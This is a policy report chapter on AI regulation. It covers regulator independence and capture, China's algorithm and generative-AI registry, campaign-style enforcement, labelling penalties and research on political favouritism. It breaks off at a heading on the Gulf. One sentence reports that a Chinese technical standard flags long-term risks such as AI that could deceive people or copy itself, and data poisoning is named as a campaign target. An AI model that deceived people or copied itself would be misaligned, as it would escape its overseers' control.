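### Captured or unaccountable regulators

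Critics object that a regulator independent of politicians may become dependent on someone else. Hanretty and Koop quote Martino Maggetti, another scholar of regulators, who wrote that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", meaning that one with little independence from politicians should be highly independent of the companies it regulates. An agency independent of politicians but dependent on companies would be worrying for AI, because developers know far more about their models than officials do, can pay much higher salaries, and can offer the access that testing depends on. A minister who wants votes might sometimes help to limit their influence.

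The Supreme Court objects that voters cannot remove an independent regulator, and that freedom from the president often produces "increased subservience to congressional direction". Barry Weingast and Mark Moran gave the second objection some support in 1983, when they argued that the FTC's priorities had followed those of the senators who oversaw it, despite its statutory independence. But the presidential control that the court prefers also has an accountability problem, because voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and very few will know whether the FTC dropped a case against a donor.

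Italy provides the strongest evidence for the critics. On 15 January 2026, finance police searched the Garante's headquarters. Rome prosecutors were investigating its president, Pasquale Stanzione, and the three other board members over alleged excessive spending and possible corruption behind its decisions (Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe* (2026)). Stanzione said he was "absolutely serene". Another member, Guido Scorza, denied responsibility but resigned, saying the authority needed credibility (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*). The allegations remain unproven, and none of the reports connects them to the chatbot cases.

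A week later, a Rome court overturned the Garante's penalty against the public broadcaster Rai, which had aired recordings of a private conversation between a culture minister and his wife on one of its investigative programmes. Legance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits* (2026) describes the judgment as a careful balance of privacy against press freedom. An authority elected by Parliament had penalised a broadcaster over a programme that embarrassed a minister. Its reasons may have been purely legal, but the case shows why protection from government instructions does not guarantee impartiality.

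Pietro Paolo Gilardino argues in *Independence as Immunity* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that European law has protected data protection authorities from outside pressure without protecting the public from the authorities. Gilardino cites a case against Meta that could have brought a €44 million fine, but the authority cut the amount sharply and the penalty then lapsed because of delays. A regulator that lets a deadline pass can help a company as much as one that takes a bribe, and outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether the delay was deliberate or the office was overloaded.

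Gilardino proposes a European ombudsman who would investigate the finances and conduct of national data protection authorities but not their decisions on particular companies. The authorities would also review one another's conflicts of interest and check for important cases that expire. Governments would still be unable to order or stop a case, which is the protection that matters most for even enforcement. The proposal would require amending the GDPR, and governments would have to let a European body inspect national ones. AI regulators could adopt an easier part of the idea now by publishing a list of the cases they open and the reason each one closes.

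## How China's algorithm registry works and why it has lasted

The rule on recommendation algorithms from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has been in force since March 2022 with its main duties intact, even though the CAC lacks the legal independence of Italy's data protection authority and no legislature voted on its AI rules. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they began.

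The 2022 rule created the algorithm registry, through which companies file certain public-facing algorithms and AI services with the CAC. Two later rules expanded it to three tracks, and a company with a popular chatbot may have entries on more than one.

| Track | Rule in force since | What a company files | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Algorithms that rank, select or recommend content, or assign work | Within 10 working days of launch |
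| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis" in Chinese rules) | January 2023 | Functions that generate or alter text, images, sound or video | Within 10 working days of launch |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | The model or service, with a safety assessment | Before launch |

### Which services have to file

The registration duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". A 2018 rule from the CAC and the police ministry defines these as services that let the public express opinions, such as forums, group chats and live streams, or services that could move people to act together.

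Whether a service has to file therefore depends on its audience. A small homework chatbot has to file if it is open to the public, while a far more capable model used only inside one company does not. The EU's threshold for systemic risk depends instead on the computing power used in training. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, describes the Chinese filing duty as covering all public-facing AI models.

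### From application to filing number

The 2022 rule sets out a filing procedure for recommendation algorithms (full text in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2022). The company submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, and the text it proposes to publish. If the papers are complete, the internet office must issue a filing number within 30 working days. The company then displays the number on its website or app. It has 10 working days to report any change to what it filed and 20 to cancel the filing if it closes the service.

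Registration is formally a notification, because the rule gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete filing. But they can assess an algorithm afterwards and set a deadline for corrections.

The public can read very little of what companies submit. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first published filings, which were usually a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo gave only a predictable description of how it ranked trending topics, saying that it added together search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplied the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". But the registry's user manual showed that companies also had to name each training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload the security report. Sheehan and Du found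 no sign that officials received the code.

Generative AI services go through a stricter process:

1. The company tests its own service against a technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, and writes an assessment report.
2. It applies through its local internet office.
3. The national CAC completes the filing, and the service joins a public list.
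4. An app that merely calls a model already on the list, for example through a programming interface, needs only to "register" with the local office.
5. The app must then show users which model it runs on, with that model's number.

The 2024 version of the technical document requires the company to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The document calls on providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but its numerical tests are about content.

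Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rule. In practice, the local and central review before launch is more demanding. For a chatbot, it works much like licensing, although the Chinese term means "filing". Qian found that the review typically takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for an app built on an existing one. A company has to finish its model before it can apply, so the wait delays the launch.

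### From 30 filings to more than 2,000 entries

The CAC published its first batch of 30 filings in August 2022, covering recommendation algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others. The generative AI track has grown much faster, and its two lists now hold a total of 2,200 entries.

| By the end of | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
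| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two rows come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the June figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October count from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November.

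Companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The lighter local track grew even faster. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications, while the CAC completed 133 filings. Those 133 included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. Companion products have had their own rules since July.

The synthetic-media track is even larger. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the synthetic-media and generative AI lists up to November 2025. The generative AI lists held fewer than 1,200 entries then, so most of the records must be synthetic-media filings, which cover individual functions of a product.

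### What the filings leave out

The registry's largest gap is in tracking model updates. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models separately, but the list shows a single entry, "DeepSeek". Companies are supposed to report changes, yet Qian found that only a few developers refiled updated models, in 2022 and 2023. The CAC's latest notice mentions one changed filing in two months, across more than 1,200 services. Officials may learn of major updates informally. But dangerous abilities usually appear in new versions, and a developer can apparently release a new version under an old filing number.

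The registry also omits systems that companies use only internally, services they run abroad, and research they do not release to the public, including military work. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore train a very powerful model and use it in its own laboratories for years without filing anything. Biden's order, by contrast, required companies to report such a training run while they were still planning it.

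Officials may also struggle to use the information they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC at a meeting. That was in the registry's early days, and the agency has presumably learned a good deal since.

Local subsidies make the totals hard to interpret. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. By comparison, the developer MiniMax said it spent about $535,000 renting computing power to train its M1 model. A reward of that size may persuade a company to file a lightly modified model it would not otherwise have launched, or to move its office to a richer district. Five provinces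 account for over 80 percent of the models in Qian's data, though that is also because talent and money were already concentrated there.

Many local governments cite the number of models filed in their area as a sign of success. This gives them a reason to want applications to go through, and local offices are the first to receive them. Qian warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation. The totals don't measure oversight well either, since a longer list doesn't mean that officials examined each service more closely.

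### Rules without a vote

The CAC adopted the 2022 rule at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021, with the agreement of the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The four bodies issued it on 31 December. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, did not vote on it or on the later measures for synthetic media and generative AI.

All three are ministry-level rules that rely on broader statutes for their authority. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA reproduces in English, cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a law on scientific progress. The closest American equivalent is the agency regulation. Like American agencies, Chinese ministries publish drafts and collect comments, but Chinese courts do not strike down ministry rules.

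The CAC is also a party body. It shares its staff and website with the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, which China's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs. Xi appears to sponsor the CAC's rules without writing them himself. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), he sets the general direction and has the last word.

Since January 2026, the rules have had a slightly stronger legal basis in Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, under which the state supports AI innovation while strengthening ethical standards, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies. The article gives the CAC stronger authority to make new AI rules but does not oblige it to keep existing ones, so the CAC and its partner ministries could probably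 close the registry without violating the statute.

### How the 2023 measures changed before adoption

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and the final version three months later. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) compares the two.

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security assessment | All providers serving the public | Providers with "public opinion" or mobilisation capability |
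| Training data | Provider answers for the legality of its sources | Lawful sources, and "effective measures" to improve quality |
| Users | Must register under their real identities | Must have a service agreement with the provider |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No separate fine, but penalties under existing laws |
| Foreign services | No specific article | The CAC can have unlawful ones blocked |
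| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |

The draft also required training data and generated content to be "true and accurate". In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls this a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never make a mistake. The final version requires providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

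Some of the softening mattered less than it appears to. Limiting the security assessment to services able to influence public opinion exempts hardly anyone if officials treat nearly every public chatbot as such a service. The change to the data rule probably helped developers more, because it replaced a guarantee they could not meet with a duty to make an effort. The explicit exemption for unreleased research also gave laboratories certainty. Zou and Zhang describe the measures as chiefly about the content of public-facing services.

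It is much harder to establish who obtained these changes. A blog by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source, lists Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several state research institutes among those that commented on the draft, but their comments may not have changed it. The list of signatories is more suggestive. The six additional agencies included the state planning agency and the science and industry ministries, all of which are responsible for promoting technology. The text needed their signatures, so they were in a position to ask for changes.

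The earlier rules show the same pattern, with better evidence. In each case the CAC issued the draft alone and the final version with other agencies. When the market regulator joined the 2022 rule, the text gained an article against using algorithms to restrict competition. It also lost a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", and DigiChina's summary doesn't explain why. Companies had some influence too. Sheehan traces how Tencent persuaded regulators to use "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes". Public pressure also played a part. In 2020 a magazine article about delivery algorithms pushing food couriers to ride dangerously caused an outcry, and within a year the draft of the 2022 rule included protections for couriers.

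In veto-player terms, China has more people to satisfy than its constitution suggests, and they obtained their changes before the rules were final.

### The planned AI law

The State Council's 2023 plan for an AI law has led to several scholarly proposals but no official text. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first in August 2023. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) explains that it would require government permits for AI activities on a "negative list" and have an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, report each year on foundation models (large models with many uses). Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law wrote another proposal, and a group at Zhejiang University released its own in October 2026.

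The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the state planning agency promised to speed up the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Another official from the agency made a similar promise about "comprehensive" legislation on 3 November, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. The legislature's standing committee met that week, and the measures listed in People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) include the agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization but no AI law. The government does not seem to have published a draft as of early December.

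The wait may be long. In the early 2000s, a government office asked scholars to work on a personal information law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and the law that took effect in 2021 contained little of their text.

Some Chinese scholars defend the delay in passing a general AI law. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026), written by two of them, argues for narrow rules first and a general law once conditions allow. Its priorities for the next three to five years include turning the registration rules into higher-level legislation to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce, which suggests that even scholars who defend the delay consider the registry's current legal basis too weak.

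An AI law could also reorganize the bureaucracy. The Academy's proposal would create a dedicated AI regulator, which might take over much of the CAC's role. The CAC can avoid that risk as long as it keeps issuing its own measures, but it is not known whether the CAC has slowed the law down.

### Why the rules have accumulated

Since 2022 the CAC and other agencies have added rules on synthetic media, generative AI, content labels, ethics reviews and AI companions, and have withdrawn none of the main ones. Even the 2023 generative AI measures, which are titled "interim", are in their fourth year.

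The rules have lasted partly because the party has the same leader and still wants to control what people read, so nobody at the top has had a reason to reverse them. The party began to worry about recommendation algorithms in 2017, when ByteDance's news app Toutiao let software choose the stories that millions of people read. In December 2020 a document from the party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the CAC published drafts on both within about 13 months.

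The bureaucracy has its own reasons to keep these rules. Sheehan describes the registry as a reusable tool, since each new rule can send companies to an existing system. The generative AI measures refer to the 2022 rule for filing and to the synthetic-media rule for labels, so repealing either would leave a gap in the measures. The CAC also has rivals. Its expertise is in online content, and Sheehan suggested in 2023 that its lead might weaken as regulation moved into other areas. The ethics-review rules, which the industry ministry helped to issue, have their own national registration platform. This competition gives the CAC a reason to keep its registry and add services to it.

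Companies have had little reason to oppose the filing requirement. Filing is mostly paperwork, competitors learn almost nothing from the published part, and the local reward may exceed the cost. Research is exempt, and updates seem to pass without a new review. Companies that already have a filing number may benefit, because newcomers have to wait months for one. The wait is a burden for small developers, but those that build on a filed model can use the quicker local route. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to comply, a duty this light was worth meeting every year, whatever the chance of repeal.

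The rules have lasted partly because the CAC dropped the most expensive requirements before adoption and did not regulate the most valuable research. They are therefore a weak precedent for a rule on frontier models.

The rules may also be less stable in practice than their survival suggests. Officials rarely need to repeal an inconvenient rule because they can apply it less strictly. Executive policies in China can also change quickly. In December 2022 the government abandoned most of its strict Covid controls within weeks, after nearly three years and under the same leader who had championed them.

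Above all, the registry has not yet been through a change of leader. Biden's AI order also lasted as long as he was in office, so there is no evidence yet that the Chinese rules are more durable. A successor to Xi might keep the registry anyway, because any party leader would want to control online content and the CAC would lobby to preserve it. The leadership could next change on schedule at the party congress due in 2027.

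## Selective enforcement and campaigns in China

China's main AI rules have been in force continuously since 2022, but officials enforce them much more strictly in some months than in others. Much of this enforcement is campaign-style, with the central government launching short, intensive crackdowns between periods of lighter enforcement. The chance of a penalty for breaking a rule can therefore rise and fall without any change to the rule's text.

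### Why officials enforce in bursts

*Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2015) describes a campaign as an unusual concentration of staff, money and political backing on one target, with a fixed deadline. Police in many countries run similar crackdowns on drunk driving before holidays. Campaigns are a common way to govern in China, and the usual explanation is that Beijing has trouble seeing what happens at lower levels. Inspectors are few and often work for local governments that depend on the companies being inspected, and bad news tends not to reach the top.

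Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) examines how the Chinese government cut pollution by closing factories, often with little regard for whether each one had complied. She argues that leaders use such blunt methods because they can far more easily check whether a local official has shut a factory than whether he has inspected it honestly. A count of deleted posts or removed apps is similarly easy to check.

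Campaigns can also get more compliance from the same number of inspections. Suppose again that a company can comply with a rule for 1 a year, stop whenever it likes, and pay a fine of 4 if officials catch it breaking the rule. Officials can catch one violator in five each year. If they spread their inspections evenly, the company expects to pay 0.8 a year in fines, which is less than 1, so it ignores the rule. If they put all their inspections into a four-month campaign, the company still expects to pay 0.8 for ignoring the rule during those months, but complying costs only 0.33, so it complies until the campaign ends and then stops.

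A four-month campaign gets the government four months of compliance instead of none, but only because the company can start and stop complying. It gives the company no extra reason to pay a large one-off cost, such as rebuilding a model's security, because concentrating inspections in four months doesn't change the total fines the company expects over the rule's life. Campaigns should therefore work better for labels on images than for expensive safety work. In a well-known example from pollution control, officials shut factories and took cars off the roads before the November 2014 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Beijing. The smog cleared for the summit and came back after the leaders left, and Beijing residents called the brief clear skies "APEC blue".

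### The crackdown on internet platforms

Until late 2020, Chinese regulators mostly left the country's large internet companies alone. Then Jack Ma, co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, gave a speech challenging the legitimacy of China's financial regulation, as HKU Bulletin's *China’s Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022) recounts. At the time, Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was days away from what would have been the world's largest sale of shares to the public.

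| Date | What officials did |
| --- | --- |
| 3 November 2020 | Shanghai's stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to start |
| 24 December 2020 | The market regulator announced an antitrust investigation of Alibaba |
| April 2021 | The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) |
| July 2021 | The CAC began a security review of Didi, a ride-hailing company that had just listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects |
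| October 2021 | The market regulator fined the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan (about $530 million) |
| March 2022 | A committee under Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish the "rectification" of platforms and to regulate more predictably |
| July 2022 | The CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) |
| July 2023 | Financial regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan (about $1 billion) |

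The fines were a small part of the damage. The legal scholar Angela Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that Alibaba lost more than 13 percent of its market value, over $100 billion, the day after the regulator announced its investigation in one sentence on its website. That loss was more than 35 times the eventual fine. When the regulator imposed the fine, the shares rose because investors had feared worse. The whole crackdown cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*.

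The crackdown eased without a court ruling or a legislative vote. By early 2022 economic growth was weak, investors had left, and Shanghai was about to enter a long Covid lockdown. On 16 March, Liu's committee clearly signaled to regulators that they should relax enforcement. In June 2022 the legislature strengthened the Anti-Monopoly Law and raised its fines, even as enforcement loosened.

The easing reached AI as well. On 12 July 2023 Premier Li Qiang met executives from platform companies and encouraged them to grow, and the CAC published its softened rules on generative AI the next day. Seven agencies had already agreed on the text, so the timing does not prove that the meeting changed it, but both events fit the broader easing.

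### Angela Zhang's account of the swings

Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) explains this history with her "dynamic pyramid model". Top leaders are at the top of the pyramid, with regulators, companies and the public below them. Regulators answer to these leaders, not to courts or voters. While the leaders favour an industry or their wishes are unclear, regulators do very little, because acting might mean going against the leaders. Once the leaders clearly want action, every agency tries to show its loyalty, and together they do too much.

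Leaders learn about the damage late because information gets distorted on its way up the hierarchy. They then reverse course abruptly, after the side effects have grown large. Zhang sees the same sequence in the end of China's Covid controls.

She thinks the crackdown was more than a personal attack on Ma. Ant presented itself as a technology company, which let it avoid the licences and capital rules that apply to financial companies and helped it reach a valuation that she puts at about $320 billion. Regulators had reason to fear for financial stability. In her account, Ma's speech then persuaded the leadership that the whole industry had slipped out of control, which is why the crackdown spread from Ant to tutoring and games companies.

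The model can fit almost any level of enforcement after the fact, as either the lax or the harsh part of the cycle, which is a weakness. Its predictions are more useful. In 2024 Zhang predicted that Chinese AI regulation would stay "very lax" for quite some time, until something really bad happened.

So far she seems about half right. Officials have been strict about what AI services show the public but lenient with the companies that build the models. China has not yet had an AI disaster that would show whether the leadership would crack down on those companies.

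Zhang also applies her model to American policy on Chinese technology companies. With little judicial oversight, a president could order a ban on TikTok, a successor could lose interest and the first president could change his mind. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which the US government imposed and later relaxed, looks similar. If Zhang is right, erratic enforcement comes mainly from executive discretion, and autocracy matters because it extends that discretion to more subjects.

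### The campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC runs several campaigns a year under the name Qinglang ("clear and bright"), on subjects from online celebrities to tipping during live streams. Its first Qinglang campaign dedicated to AI began on 30 April 2025 and lasted three months. Officials first removed illegal AI applications and enforced labelling rules, then turned to impersonation, rumours and pornography, according to China Daily (2025). TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai's office looked for unregistered services, cloned faces and voices, and tools that undress people in photographs.

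A year later, the CAC launched a second campaign, lasting four months. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists the campaign's new concerns, including AI agents, digital humans (realistic artificial presenters) and data poisoning (planting bad material for AI systems to learn from or repeat). Other new concerns were cultural, including distorted versions of classic novels and low-grade AI material that officials called "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In July the authorities added a separate four-month campaign against AI content that harms children, including "toxic animations", according to the OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026).

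| Action | AI products dealt with | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 campaign, to 20 June | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| Action on missing labels, February 2026 | Not given | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 2026 campaign, first phase, to early July | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2026 campaign, second phase, to 2 September | Over 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 |

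The number of AI products rose fourfold from the first campaign's opening phase to the second's, and the number of items rose more than sixfold. The 2025 figures come from *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025), and the February figures come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The other figures are the CAC's own, from its notice of 6 July 2026 and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

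A rise like that could mean more misuse, stricter officials or more counting. The 2025 figures suggest that counting matters a great deal. By 12 June 2025, Shanghai had reported over 820,000 removed posts and about 2,700 AI agents taken down. On 20 June, the national totals were 960,000 items and 3,500 products. Unless the definitions differ, Shanghai supplied about 85 percent of the items and three quarters of the products. Large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based there, which explains some of its share, but other provinces were probably also reporting less, or doing less.

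The 14,000 products of early 2026 are more than six times the 2,200 entries on the registry's two generative AI lists in October. Most of them must have been small websites, apps and agents that were never on those lists. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) tells companies that sweeps are most likely to hit unfiled services with many users or illegal content, which would be a sensible use of limited staff.

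Some companies broke the filing rule because they misunderstood it. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, describe a company that built a question-and-answer feature on a model another firm had already filed. The company assumed it had nothing left to do. During an inspection, local officials found that it still had to file or register its own product, and made it correct the problem.

### Missing labels and small fines

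The best-known AI penalty was against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On 28 April 2026 the CAC said that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively, breaching the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labels. They were the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad); Maoxiang, an app for chatting with invented characters; and Jimeng, an image and video generator (Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Officials summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem and issued warnings. They also penalised the individuals responsible, according to China Daily (2026). Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

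The authorities have responded more bluntly to users who post unlabelled AI-generated material, removing more than 98,000 accounts around the same time, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). In November 2025 the CAC had already acted against a batch of apps over missing labels, summoning their operators, setting deadlines and removing apps from app stores (Bird & Bird's *China TMT*).

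Published fines are small. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition involving AI. It fined one Shanghai company 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) over AI calling software for loan brokers (Digital Policy Alert, *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 200’000 fine*) and another 62,692.70 yuan (about $9,000) for deceptive marketing of AI services (Digital Policy Alert, *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62’692.7 fine*). Alibaba's 2021 fine was about 90,000 times the larger of these. Both AI cases were based on competition law, not on the CAC's AI rules, which set no fines of their own for generative services.

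Even when fines are small, companies can face serious risks. An app removed from app stores earns nothing, and Chambers reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic output. The Alibaba case showed that an announcement alone can cost a listed company far more than any penalty.

No published action seems to have concerned severe risks from frontier models. The 2026 campaign came closest with its work against data poisoning. The CAC also said it had removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, but did not say which rules. It praised the developer MiniMax for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. One reason for the lack of action on severe risks is that officials have little to enforce, because China's main framework document on AI safety risks is not binding, as Legal 500 points out.

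Police inspections look somewhat more closely at how companies build their systems. In early December 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau said that over 60 percent of the companies it had inspected that year had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. More than 200 AI services also fell short of China's cybersecurity protection requirements. The bureau criticised a leading model developer for failing to supervise the outside workers who labelled its data, but it did not name any companies.

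### Why the counts do not prove favouritism

When more than half of the inspected companies have broken some rule, officials can find grounds to punish almost anyone, so it matters a great deal how they choose. The published totals contain very little information about that choice. The invented figures below show why.

| Invented figures | 50 politically connected firms | 50 other firms | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
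| Violations | 20 | 40 | Twofold |
| Penalties | 5 | 20 | Fourfold |
| Penalties per firm | 0.1 | 0.4 | Fourfold |
| Share of violations penalised | 25% | 50% | Twofold |

Officials penalise unconnected firms at four times the rate of connected firms, partly because unconnected firms break the rule twice as often. Their violations are also twice as likely to lead to a penalty. Only this second difference might be favouritism, so comparing penalties per firm would overstate it.

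Whether penalties show favouritism depends heavily on how many violations each group of firms committed, which nobody has counted. Suppose politically connected firms receive 5 penalties and other firms receive 20. If connected firms committed 20 violations and other firms committed 80, officials penalised a quarter of the violations in each group, and there is no sign of favouritism. If each group committed 40, officials penalised other firms four times as often per violation.

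Even a correctly measured gap in enforcement per violation isn't conclusive evidence of selective enforcement, because some violations may be more serious than others. A missing label matters more on a video watched by ten million people than on one watched by ten. A researcher would have to compare violations of similar seriousness.

The CAC's totals don't show how penalties were divided between firms, and its September notice masked most offenders' names with strings such as "N**t". The CAC did name ByteDance, but outsiders can't judge whether that action was selective without knowing whether rival video tools had the same faults. ByteDance's Jianying is very popular, so a regulator choosing purely by risk might well have started with it.

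The CAC does name companies to praise them. In July it cited Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as examples of good controls. In September it praised ByteDance's Douyin and Doubao, a little over four months after penalising three of the company's products. ByteDance may have fixed its labels quickly, or large developers may be able to repair their standing in a way that an anonymous app cannot. The notices don't show which explanation is right.

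### Research on political favouritism

Worker deaths help get around the problem of uncounted violations because they are much harder for a company to hide than a missing safety rail. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared worker death rates at Chinese companies whose senior executives had held important government posts with those at similar companies without such executives. The rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at the other companies. The pattern also appeared when they followed the same companies over time.

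Their evidence on inspections is more relevant to AI. In years without a death, officials recorded fewer major safety violations at connected companies, even though their workplaces were more dangerous. In years with a death, they recorded violations at the same rate at connected and unconnected companies. Connections seem to have protected companies from enforcement between fatal accidents but given them little protection after one. The link between connections and deaths was also weaker in provinces where officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion, so pressure from above can reduce favouritism as well as cause it.

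The study is observational, and dangerous companies may have had more reason to hire former officials. Following companies over time reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

Other studies look at who has bargaining power or protection. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003), in *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation*, found that private factories had less power than state-owned ones to negotiate down their pollution charges, and that factories in financial trouble had more. The second result need not be political favouritism in the ordinary sense, since officials may want to save jobs. In *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018), Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu found that officials with personal ties to Xi Jinping appeared to escape investigation, whereas ties to the other six members of the party's top committee gave no special protection. The study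 covers officials, so this finding applies to companies only by analogy.

None of these studies covers AI, and no published study seems to have tested whether Chinese AI enforcement favours connected companies. Labelling rules would be a good place to start testing this because outsiders can observe violations. A researcher could generate images with a few hundred filed services, check which ones carry the required labels, and compare the failures with the companies that officials later penalise. The masked names would be the main obstacle to this comparison.

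### The case for campaigns and for leniency

Defenders of campaigns can reply that they are quick, visible and suited to a field with thousands of new products every year. The newsletter ocpl argues in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* that regulators in practice try to keep non-compliance within a tolerable range, and that recurring campaigns deter companies in a way that the written rules cannot yet. On this view, nobody should expect regulators to punish every violator.

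The registry allows a rough test because unregistered services were a main target of the 2026 campaign. The monthly rates below come from the official totals at successive dates.

| Period | New filings a month | New local registrations a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2025 | About 69 | About 65 |
| January–April 2026 | 30 | About 24 |
| May–June 2026, campaign under way | 60 | 34 |
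| July–August 2026, campaign under way | 62 | About 67 |
| September–October 2026, after the campaign | About 67 | 112 |

Filings doubled once the campaign began, but only to the pace of late 2025, so the early months of 2026 may just have been slow. Local registrations are better evidence of the campaign's effect, because they rose well above their earlier pace and kept rising for two months after the campaign was due to end, which a brief scare alone would not produce. Local subsidies and the general growth of AI products could also explain some of the rise. A company has to register only once, so it can't stop complying in September as it could with labels.

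Enforcement may also be becoming more regular. The CAC has now run an AI campaign two springs in a row, and a campaign repeated every spring would be more like an annual inspection than the shock of 2020.

The leniency towards model developers may be deliberate. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes it as a way to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones. She thinks the stricter platform crackdown that came just before brought few benefits, failed to attract new competitors and strengthened the companies that were already dominant. A leadership that wants strong AI developers has good reason not to repeat it.

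Whether mild treatment of AI companies counts as selective enforcement depends on who benefits. The 2023 measures call for tolerant and prudent supervision that varies with the type of service, so treating all young AI companies mildly arguably follows the rule, but treating a national champion more mildly than an equal rival would not. The published record is too thin to show which is happening.

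Zhang's account also shows a drawback of deliberate leniency. Regulators who have not looked closely at model developers for years will know little about them when the leadership suddenly demands action. In 2021 that ignorance cost investors a great deal of money. With a frontier model, the event that ends the leniency could be the harm that the rules should have prevented.

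## AI programmes and rules in the Gulf monarchies

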